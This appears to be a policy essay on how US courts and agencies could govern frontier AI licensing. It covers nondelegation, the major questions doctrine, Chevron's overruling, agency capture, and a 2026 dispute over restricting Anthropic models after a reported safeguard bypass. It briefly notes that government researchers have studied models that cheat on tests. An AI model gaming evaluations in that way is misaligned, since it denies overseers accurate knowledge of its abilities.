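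For frontier AI, consistency across issues seems especially valuable. Because strong safeguards can offset a model's capability, it makes little sense for separate judges to assess the two independently. But consistency over time matters too, and AI policy has already shifted. President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, which included reporting duties for developers, in January 2025 and signed his own order on frontier models in June 2026. Putting the basic duties in a statute would reduce such shifts while leaving an agency to keep the details consistent.

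Stephenson calls his contrast a rough generalisation and says it would be hard to test. He also notes that courts mostly cannot write detailed regulations, so the choice between agency and court arises mainly for broad terms such as "reasonable safeguards". Congress left this kind of term to judges in the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which it wrote as a general prohibition and expected the courts to define.

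### How much may Congress hand over?

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give that power away. It may let an agency fill in the details of a law if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on nondelegation grounds only twice, both times in 1935.

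The U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed the old test by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Some lawyers had expected the Court to become stricter after four justices showed interest in doing so in 2019. The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money from telecommunications companies but had set no maximum. The challengers argued that the charge was a tax and that Congress had to set a numerical limit on it.

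Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the whole economy than when it concerns a narrow technical matter, such as what counts as a country grain elevator. Kagan found enough guidance in the telecommunications statute because it specified whom the fund should help and required the services to be essential, widely used and affordable. The word "sufficient" also stopped the commission from raising more than those services needed.

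Kagan also explained why a number is a poor test of whether Congress has kept control. If a law let the commission collect any amount up to $5 trillion, the cap would not really limit the commission. An AI law could fail in the same way if Congress let an agency license every model trained with more than 10^26 operations but gave no grounds for refusing a licence. The statute would give the agency almost no guidance, despite its precise threshold.

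The Court also accepted the telecommunications statute's description of the subsidised services as "evolving", because the statute's other criteria still constrained the commission. Congress could therefore tell an agency to keep a capability threshold up to date without fixing its value. Germany's Constitutional Court had accepted similarly open standards for nuclear safety in its Kalkar ruling of 1978. The American justices also let a private company prepare the financial estimates, because the commission could revise them and had the final say. An AI agency could probably use private testers on the same terms.

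Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. In 2019 Gorsuch had proposed that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only to fill in the details. Opponents of the current "intelligible principle" test soon brought another case, about the phase-out of hydrofluorocarbons, heat-trapping gases used in refrigeration. According to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*, the law and the EPA's rules under it require an 85 per cent cut in their use by 2036, and a Georgia refrigerants company wanted the Court to modify or replace the test. The West Virginia Attorney General argued in a 2026 brief that the test "must go".

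The Court refused the case in June 2026 without giving reasons (Clark 2026, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*). The refusal sets no precedent, so the argument could be raised again. A stricter doctrine would not necessarily make Congress write better laws. Stephenson observes that it would in effect move a good deal of power from agencies to courts, and judges would then have to decide which technical choices are really policy.

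### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, a court asks whether Congress actually gave an agency the power it claims. This differs from the nondelegation doctrine, which concerns whether Congress was allowed to hand over the power at all. When the claimed power has great economic or political importance, the major questions doctrine requires clear language in the statute.

The Supreme Court first used the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* in June 2022. The EPA had relied on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act for a plan to shift electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The Court said that a claim to such broad authority needed "clear congressional authorization", and that the Act did not provide it. Critiques such as Brookings' *As technology races forward* argue that the ruling weakened the agencies best placed to respond to AI just as the technology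 arrived.

The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under a 1977 emergency-powers law that lets the president "regulate" importation. Six justices held that the law did not authorise tariffs, but only three of them, Chief Justice John Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. These three pointed out that no president had used the law for tariffs in almost 50 years and that the sums were far larger than those in earlier cases. They also refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute.

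Ronald Levin, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine now looks weaker. Roberts never suggested that the case would have come out differently without it, and Barrett said that her version just applies ordinary methods of interpretation. Levin may underestimate the doctrine, at least for domestic regulation. The three dissenters in the tariff case, Thomas, Alito and Brett Kavanaugh, had all joined the majority in *West Virginia*. They voted to uphold a president's tariffs partly because of his broad authority in foreign policy, and they might well be less generous to an agency that regulates American software companies. Anyone planning an AI law should assume that a majority of the Court still supports the doctrine.

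### Would an AI licensing scheme survive?

If the Commerce Department tried to license frontier models under an existing law, the scheme would probably fail under the major questions doctrine. It would give the department control over which models some of the country's largest companies could sell, and no agency has claimed such a power over general-purpose AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, concluded that an agency would need new legislation to run a licensing scheme. Van Arsdale and Frazier think even an agency's definition of "frontier AI" could count as a major question if the agency issued it without clear authority.

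Mark and Scher thought that emergency powers might still allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. The tariff ruling makes that harder, though it concerned only tariffs. The 1977 law lets a president block transactions only if they involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. That might cover the sale of a model to a foreign buyer, but the law is a poor basis for requiring an American company to get permission before releasing its own model at home.

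The current federal testing programme avoids the problem because it is voluntary, although Conner describes it as a "de facto" licensing system. If officials began to punish developers who declined to take part, a developer could ask a court whether any statute allowed the punishment.

A new statute would have a much better chance in court. If Congress wrote that nobody may release a frontier model without a licence from the Commerce Department, the department would have the clear authorisation that the major questions doctrine requires. Explicit wording has mattered more since 2024, when courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Courts could still apply the doctrine to an agency that stretched its powers. If Congress created licences to prevent cyberattacks, for instance, the department would take a legal risk by using them to block a model for being too good at political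 persuasion.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, whether a court upheld a licensing statute would depend on how much guidance it gave the agency. Courts have upheld a law that told an agency to be "generally fair and equitable", so even an instruction to license models "in the public interest" might survive. But a licensing scheme for frontier AI could affect the whole economy, and the Supreme Court expects the most guidance for schemes that do. It would be safer for Congress to name the harms it wants to prevent, state how much risk is acceptable, list the evidence the agency must consider and say who bears the burden of proof when a test is inconclusive. Those choices would give the agency a policy and limits that a court could check it had followed.

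Such a statute would also have a fair chance of passing Gorsuch's stricter test. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is surely a matter of policy, while choosing the hacking tasks for a test is a detail. The capability threshold is harder to classify, because setting it involves both measurement and a judgement about danger. If two more justices adopted Gorsuch's view, a law that left the threshold entirely to an agency could be struck down. Congress could make that less likely by describing the danger in words, such as the ability to shut down a hospital network without expert help, and letting the agency decide which test score corresponds to it.

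A statute can also be too detailed. *Legal Considerations* warns that if Congress authorises an agency only to update a compute threshold, the agency may be unable to use any other measure when the technology changes. For example, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations. An agency with that power could respond by lowering the threshold, but it might have no authority to switch to capability tests. A statute that let the agency choose among several named measures would avoid this problem without giving it unlimited discretion.

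A licensing law that delegates carefully could still face a free-speech challenge, because developers might argue that publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. The issue matters most for open-weight models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

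## How far can an expert agency be trusted to decide?

Even a carefully written licensing statute would leave most of the technical work to an agency. Its staff would choose the hacking tasks, run the tests, interpret the results and perhaps set the threshold.

An agency can hire people who do nothing but test models, whereas legislators have to deal with every subject and judges see only the disputes brought to them. It can also examine models that the public may not see, because a company that would never publish an unfinished model may lend it to officials who have to keep it confidential. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding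 Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

An expert agency gains experience by doing the same work continuously. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the example of the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. People who do this every year learn to recognize misleading results. CAISI's researchers have written about models that cheat on tests, a problem a judge might see once in a career. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, adds that a government with its own experts is less likely to be surprised by a new capability.

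An agency can also change a test or a threshold without waiting for Congress. But formal rulemaking is slow, so officials in a hurry tend to use guidance, voluntary agreements or private letters to individual companies. These all skip the public comments that might catch mistakes.

### Capture

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is common, because companies care intensely about the rules for their own industry and most voters hardly notice them. Capture can happen without bribery, because an official who hears every day from developers, and almost never from the hospitals that hackers might attack, may come to see things as the developers do.

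Frontier AI makes regulatory capture easier. If testing is voluntary, an agency that offends a company may lose access to its next model. The people best able to uncover a model's hidden hacking skills have often worked for a developer, and a developer can usually pay them more than the government can. A tester who hopes to join a company has a reason to go easy on its models. Congress could make staff wait a few years before joining a developer, or forbid them to own shares in AI companies, but strict rules would make it harder to hire anyone who understands the tests.

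CAISI's mission also creates a conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page that uses the centre's newest name, lists the centre's tasks as including testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and securing American dominance of international standards. An official who has to help American AI companies sell abroad may find it awkward to announce that one of their models is dangerous. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, promoting nuclear power and licensing reactors, until Congress split it up in 1974.

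The evidence of capture in 2026 is mixed. The 30-day review of new models that President Trump requested in June was reportedly going to last 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the British foreign affairs institute Chatham House. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also reviewed a draft of the government's testing framework that the public has not seen. It made sense to consult the companies because they know how long testing takes, but nobody consulted the public. But also in June, the Commerce Department forced one of the largest AI companies to withdraw its best models, which a captured agency would be unlikely to do.

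### CAISI can test but not compel

CAISI runs unclassified tests of skills relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons. It also writes voluntary guidelines, assesses foreign models and helps other agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence services, develop tests. It works with developers only under voluntary agreements. It cannot set a binding threshold, delay a release or demand a model, so a developer in the running cyberattack dispute could refuse to let CAISI test its model.

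CAISI's budget is small. According to ABC News, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives. IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into statute, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

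CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that nobody had given a reason. The head of NIST has been acting director since, and other staff have left. The centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the federal government adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but it still had its old name during the events of that summer.

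In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings. His *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise, but argued that open findings help researchers and companies, for example by warning them about security flaws in Chinese models. CAISI did later post an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, but that is little help to anyone who wants to know how safe American models are.

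In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but more money would not make the findings more believable if outsiders could not read them.

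### Who can fire the regulator?

The traditional American way to protect expert regulators from politics was the independent commission. Its members served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to *The End of the Independent Agency*, an account by the law firm Sidley. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the heads of agencies that use it. He reasoned that these officials are accountable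 to the president, and the president to the public, only if the president can remove them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*, accused the majority of taking power from Congress and making it easier for presidents to defy the law.

Congress could still create a commission to license frontier models, but it probably could not stop a president from firing the members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the *Slaughter* ruling will probably cover commissions that sue in federal court, issue binding rules or decide claims. An AI licensing body would do at least some of these things. Roberts suggested that the Federal Reserve is different, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered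 independent* (2026). But a body that licensed and fined AI companies would resemble the FTC much more than the Federal Reserve.

Roberts left one exception, which allows Congress to set up independent agencies to help with its own work, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. That seems to leave room for an office that tests models and reports to Congress, as the Office of Technology Assessment once reported on lie detectors. Such an office could publish an inconvenient result without fear of the president, but it could not stop a model's release.

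Roberts has a point about accountability. If a regulator sets a lax threshold and hackers then use a model to shut down hospitals, voters can blame the president who chose the regulator. If an independent commission sets the threshold, voters have a harder time knowing whom to blame.

The drawback is the instability over time that Stephenson expected of agencies. Suppose an agency sets the threshold one point too high under one president and one point too low under the next. The errors average out to zero, but each does harm while it lasts. If the harm grows with the square of the error, as in the earlier delegation model, this agency does exactly as much harm as one that is always a point too high. A commission with staggered terms would probably have changed the threshold more gradually.

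The ruling changed little for CAISI and the NSA, because neither had this kind of independence. Congress can still limit political control by putting the criteria in the statute, requiring the agency to publish its results and reasons, funding it for several years at a time, and letting the courts review its decisions. A president could still replace the head of the agency, but the new head would have to explain publicly why a model that had failed a month earlier now passed.

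### The June order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop its classified test and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA has the final say on which models qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that it is unusual to give this decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

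The order lets developers ask the government whether a model is covered and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive early access after the government's 30-day review. It also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The NSA is a sensible place to look for expertise, since breaking into computers is part of its job. Keeping the test tasks secret is also useful, because developers could train their models on leaked tasks, and attackers might learn from them which weaknesses worry the government.

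But the tasks can be kept secret without keeping everything else secret, just as a driving examiner can publish the pass mark without the questions. Ropes & Gray points out that, under the order, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. The NSA could reply that even describing the threshold might reveal something about its own hacking abilities. That might justify withholding some details from the public, but it is a weaker reason to withhold them from a developer that has agreed to be tested.

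The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the NSA director helps to set the standard and then decides who meets it, with no outside check. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision, but the extra step would take time.

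The NSA also has its own interest in the model. Chatham House reports that Anthropic engineers are said to be helping the agency use Mythos against foreign adversaries. This work must teach the agency a lot about what the model can do, but an agency that relies on a model for its own operations is not a neutral judge of who else should have it.

### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, so in practice the export control also banned the models within the United States.

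A reported way to bypass the models' safeguards had prompted the order. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes a "frenzied process" inside the administration after an Amazon researcher found the problem and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on the warning.

Anthropic disagreed with the government about how serious the problem was. It called the finding narrow and said that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new models from reaching the public. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the research, also disagreed with the government, saying that the research served defensive purposes and did not show a real failure of the safeguards (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Anthropic had given her the paper, and neither she nor the company could show what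 other evidence the government might have had.

On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of American companies and agencies. Four days later it lifted the remaining restrictions, and on 1 July Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide again.

OpenAI had meanwhile also delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it offered the model only to a few partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

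The White House finished its testing framework in early August, roughly on schedule. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. The White House still declined to publish the framework. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also would not say when companies would start using it.

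### Who judged the evidence?

The available accounts suggest that a small number of political appointees made the decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the letter to Anthropic. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control office, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. So the agencies that the president had assigned on 2 June to measure cyberattack skill did not formally review a decision about it on 12 June.

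Outsiders also cannot tell whether CAISI tested the reported problem, though it belongs to the same department. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out at the time that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Most of what the public knew came from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the matter.

| | CAISI | NSA | Commerce's export control office |
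|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Tests models with the developer's consent | Its director decides which models are "covered" | Restricts foreign access to technology |
| Can it force a developer to act? | No | Not under the June order | Yes |
| What outsiders can see | Some research and assessments of Chinese models | No tests or thresholds | Neither the June order nor its reasons |

The main weakness of the arrangement, as the table shows, was that Commerce could stop a release without having to show that any specialist had tested the model, while CAISI had specialists but no power to stop a release. The case for expert agencies depends on the people who understand the evidence having some influence over the decision, and in June nobody outside the government could tell whether they did.

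### Could Anthropic have gone to court?

Anthropic could have sued, but a court would probably have refused to consider whether the government had judged the evidence correctly. According to Just Security, the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets Commerce send a company a private letter requiring a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one as broad as this.

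A company can ordinarily challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies operate. The 2018 law exempts export control decisions from such challenges and from the usual notice and comment. Companies can probably still bring some claims. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld a similar exemption in an older export law but said courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their powers.

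If Commerce relied on the part of the law about weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic might therefore have argued that skill at finding software flaws has nothing to do with such weapons. It might also have argued that the government was punishing it, since the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labeled a "supply chain risk". Both are legal arguments, but the exemption keeps judges from considering the technical question of whether the reported problem made the models dangerous.

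A full lawsuit usually takes months, so it probably would not have been decided before Commerce lifted the restrictions after 18 days, though a judge can suspend an order sooner in an emergency. OpenAI had even less to challenge in court, because it had agreed to a request and was not under an order.

### Emergency brake or unwritten licence?

Defenders of the government can argue that it was responding to an emergency, and that it makes no sense to spend a month collecting public comments when a new model might help strangers break into hospitals and power grids. The government acted within days, restored access for selected organisations after two weeks, and ended the restrictions soon after. Publishing the details of the problem could have helped attackers. Critics accept part of this argument. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe AI, though it wanted a fair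 and open process set out in a statute. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Conner nevertheless argues that the events amount to licensing without a licensing law. The government had shown what it could do to Anthropic, and two weeks later OpenAI held back its own model when asked. He doubts that a programme is voluntary if companies have seen a competitor punished. Without public criteria, he warns, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the other, or favour a company in which the president's family had invested. He argues that outsiders would have no way to find out, though he doesn't show that anyone has done this.

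The restrictions also had drawbacks for security. Chatham House notes that they cut off foreign cyber defenders and the European Union lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic offered it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that AI companies might respond by keeping more models to themselves and telling the government less about their weaknesses. That would be especially damaging for an agency that can test models only with their developers' consent, because it would know less about the next dangerous model.

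The quick reversal is weaker evidence of a working system than it looks. Commerce may have lifted the restrictions because Anthropic had fixed the problem, because the problem was never serious, or because allies and companies complained. Developers would draw a different lesson about the government's expectations from each explanation, and the government has not said publicly which is right.

The case for emergency action on 12 June is strong, because waiting might have been dangerous. It is much weaker for the framework, which officials had two months to write and which was still secret in September. An emergency power also needs limits to stop it from becoming permanent. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

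A time limit would have helped a good deal. The law could have ended any such restriction after 21 days unless the agency published its reasons, with the dangerous details removed. Commerce could still have done everything it did in June, because it lifted the controls on the eighteenth day.

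## What changed when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference?

Export controls are unusual because Congress has exempted them from almost all court review. Developers can challenge most other agency decisions in court, and the judge then usually has to decide what the statute means before looking at any evidence. Between 1984 and 2024, when a statute was unclear, federal judges often had to accept the agency's reading even if they preferred another. Since June 2024, they have had to choose the reading they think best.

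This matters for technical questions because a definition can decide whether a test is relevant. If a court reads "dangerous" to mean more dangerous than the tools attackers already have, an agency that measured only the model's own skill has measured the wrong thing, however good its test was.

### The two steps

The old rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required companies to get a permit before building or modifying a "stationary source" of pollution. The EPA decided that a whole plant could count as one source. A company could then modify one machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Environmentalists wanted each machine to count separately, and the statute did not settle the matter.

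The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's reading and gave lower courts a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If so, Congress's answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court asked only whether the agency's reading was permissible. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin point out in *After Chevron* that the doctrine made a practical difference only when a court disagreed with a reading that was still reasonable.

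The justices in Chevron gave several reasons for deferring to agencies. Filling a gap in a statute often means making policy, agency staff know the subject better than judges do, and agencies, unlike judges, answer to an elected president. Later decisions turned these reasons into a presumption that Congress wanted agencies to resolve ambiguities in the statutes they administered.

An agency could also replace its reading of a statute with a new one and receive the same deference. It could depart from a court's earlier reading too, unless that court had called the statute unambiguous. Deference sometimes favoured looser rules, as in *Chevron* itself, where the EPA's reading eased requirements for factories. If Congress had passed a vague AI law in those years, judges would have had to accept a lax reading from one administration and a strict one from the next, provided that both were reasonable.

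The Supreme Court gradually added conditions for *Chevron* deference. The agency had to be in charge of the statute, it normally had to adopt its reading after public comment or a formal hearing, and the question could not be a "major" one. A private letter like the one Commerce sent to Anthropic in June 2026 would probably not have qualified. The Supreme Court last deferred under *Chevron* in 2016, but lower courts kept using it.

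### Who pays for the observer?

The case that ended Chevron deference concerned a 2020 federal rule that required some herring boats to carry observers to collect data, and to pay for them when the government did not. The agency estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, which could reduce an owner's yearly returns by up to 20 per cent. The statute allowed the agency to require observers and made certain other fleets pay for them, but it did not mention payment by herring boats.

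Two appeals courts upheld the rule, and the Supreme Court considered only whether to keep *Chevron*. Dewey and Jenks (2024), in *Supreme Court Overturns Chevron Doctrine, Expands Power of Judiciary*, note that the agency had already halted the programme in 2023 and repaid the boats.

On 28 June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Chief Justice Roberts based the decision on a section of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 that requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The same section requires courts to defer to agencies on other matters. They may overturn a policy choice only if it is arbitrary, and a finding of fact from a formal hearing only if it lacks substantial evidence. Because the section sets no deferential standard for questions of law, Roberts concluded that Congress had not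 wanted one.

Roberts also rejected the presumption that Congress means to give an agency power when it leaves a statute unclear. Legislators may do so by accident, or because they never thought of the question. When two private companies argue over an unclear statute, a judge looks for its best meaning. Roberts saw no reason to do otherwise when one of the parties is an agency, and wrote of an agency's reading that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible".

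Justice Kagan replied in her dissent that the 1946 law does not specify how strictly courts should review legal questions. She argued that a judge who asks whether an agency's reading is reasonable is still deciding a question of law. She added that Congress could have abolished *Chevron* at any time in 40 years, and that she knew of only two statutes that told courts not to apply it. The majority conceded that the 1946 law does not expressly require judges to decide legal questions anew, and relied instead on what courts had done before 1946. The law's wording alone does not seem to settle the argument, and the two sides also disagreed about the earlier history.

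### What agencies kept

The ruling left agencies with a good deal of power. Most usefully for AI, Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. One of the Court's examples is a federal law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as defined by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations. Congress can also tell an agency to fill in the details of a scheme, or use flexible words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". In these cases, a reviewing court decides for itself whether Congress granted discretion and where its limits lie. Within those limits, it checks only that the agency reasoned properly.

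An agency's reading of a statute can also persuade a court without binding it. This is called Skidmore respect, after a 1944 case about whether employees' waiting time counted as work. The Supreme Court said that judges could learn from the Labor Department's experience, and that the weight they gave its view should depend on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it was. In Loper Bright, Chief Justice Roberts added that a reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute and has kept it since. That is awkward for an AI regulator, which may have good reasons to change its reading as models improve.

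Agencies keep most of their authority over facts too. If officials find that a model solved 64 hacking tasks, a judge will normally accept that count.

The difficult cases mix questions of law and fact. In the newsboy case that Judge Barron described, the Supreme Court accepted the labour board's conclusion that newsboys were employees. Roberts treated that as a decision tied to particular facts, which left the courts in charge of what the statute meant. Kagan answered that if judges defer on whether newsboys are employees, they are deferring on what "employee" means. A finding that a particular AI model is "dangerous" also mixes law and fact. Even the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), an advocacy group's defence of the ruling, says it is unclear what deference such mixed questions should get.

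Court decisions that upheld particular rules under *Chevron* also remain in force, but they protect few if any rules on frontier AI. A different ruling may matter more to developers. Bamberger and colleagues report that three days after *Loper Bright*, the Court held that the time limit for challenging a rule starts when the rule injures the person suing, not when the agency adopts it. A company founded in 2032 might therefore be able to challenge a threshold set in 2027, long after older developers had adjusted to it.

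### People who know about AI

At oral argument, Justice Kagan called AI possibly "the next big piece of legislation on the horizon", according to FedScoop's *Chevron’s downfall highlights need for clear artificial intelligence laws*. She said Congress would presumably want "people who actually know about AI" to decide the policy questions that such a law left open. In her dissent, after mentioning climate change, health care, finance and transport, she asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" She predicted that courts would now play a "commanding role" in all these fields.

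Justice Kagan's more detailed examples show why she thought judges were unsuited to this work. The Food and Drug Administration regulates "proteins", so someone has to decide when an alpha amino acid polymer counts as one. She doubted that many judges would feel confident deciding this, and suggested they would first have to ask what such a polymer was. Another statute ordered officials to restore the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon, so they had to decide how many sightseeing flights to allow and at what hours. An expert can measure the noise, but someone still has to weigh the interests of hikers against those of airlines. A frontier AI law would raise both technical questions and conflicts between interests.

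The majority thought judges could interpret technical statutes without deferring to agencies. Roberts wrote that courts interpret such statutes all the time, with help from parties and outside groups that file briefs and are "steeped in the subject matter". The agency can also explain its experience to the court, and Congress can amend the statute if it dislikes the result. Justice Gorsuch added that since 2016 the Court had decided complicated cases about Medicare payments, water pollution and immigration without relying on *Chevron*.

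Roberts's answer is more convincing for Medicare than for frontier AI. Hospitals, insurers and patients' groups know a lot about hospital payments, so a judge hears from several well-informed sides. In a dispute about an unreleased model, the company bringing the case has most of the knowledge. Outside experts may have seen the model only on the company's terms, as METR did at Anthropic. Amending the statute is also a slow remedy when models change every few months.

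Kagan assumed that deferring to an agency means deferring to its experts, but under *Chevron* a court could owe the same deference to a reading that political appointees had chosen over their staff's advice. If specialists had no influence on a decision, as may have happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026, the case for trusting the agency over a judge rests on the president's accountability to voters and has little to do with knowledge of AI.

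### One benchmark under three regimes

Suppose Congress requires a licence for any model that would "materially increase the risk of catastrophic harm". After taking public comments, the agency issues a rule that a model meets this description if it solves at least 60 of 100 tasks on a cyberattack benchmark. A developer's new model solves 64.

The developer accepts the score but sues over the definition, which can reasonably be read in two ways. The developer argues that a model increases risk only if it lets attackers do something they cannot already do, and that a model anyone can download solves 62 of the same tasks. The agency compares the new model with a world in which attackers have no such tools, so the new model can increase risk even if another dangerous model already exists.

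Under *Chevron*, the court would first check whether Congress had answered the question. The statute does not specify what to compare the risk with, so the court would go to the second step, find the agency's reading permissible and uphold it, even if the judges thought the developer had the better argument. The developer could still claim that the agency had chosen the number 60 arbitrarily. A new Secretary could later adopt the developer's reading, and a court would have to accept that as well.

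Under *Loper Bright*, if the statute grants the agency no discretion, the judges must decide which comparison is better. They might well favour the developer, since to "increase" a risk means to make it greater than it was. They would then strike down the 60-point rule even if the benchmark was excellent, because the score measures a model's skill, not how much the model adds to what attackers already have. The agency could ask for Skidmore respect and explain, for instance, that downloadable models disappear behind better safeguards or that attackers combine several tools. But if this was the agency's first rule under a new law, it would have no long record of consistency to cite.

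The agency could also argue that "materially" is a flexible word like "appropriate", and that Congress used it to leave room for judgement. If the court agreed, the agency would get most of its discretion back.

Future Secretaries would also have to follow a court's reading until Congress changed the statute or a higher court disagreed. Appeals courts in different regions might reach different answers until the Supreme Court stepped in, and that would be awkward for a company offering the same model in every region. Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gave FedScoop a similar warning about federal AI rules. Kagan cited research suggesting that *Chevron* had made judges less likely to divide along party lines.

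Now suppose the statute covers models that materially increase the risk of catastrophic harm "as determined by the Secretary". The court would still interpret the statute independently, but would probably conclude that Congress had left this judgement to the Secretary. It would then ask whether the Secretary had stayed within the statute's limits and given good reasons. Either comparison would fit within those limits, so the court would probably uphold the 60-point rule.

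| | *Chevron* | *Loper Bright*, no grant | *Loper Bright*, "as determined by the Secretary" |
|---|---|---|---|
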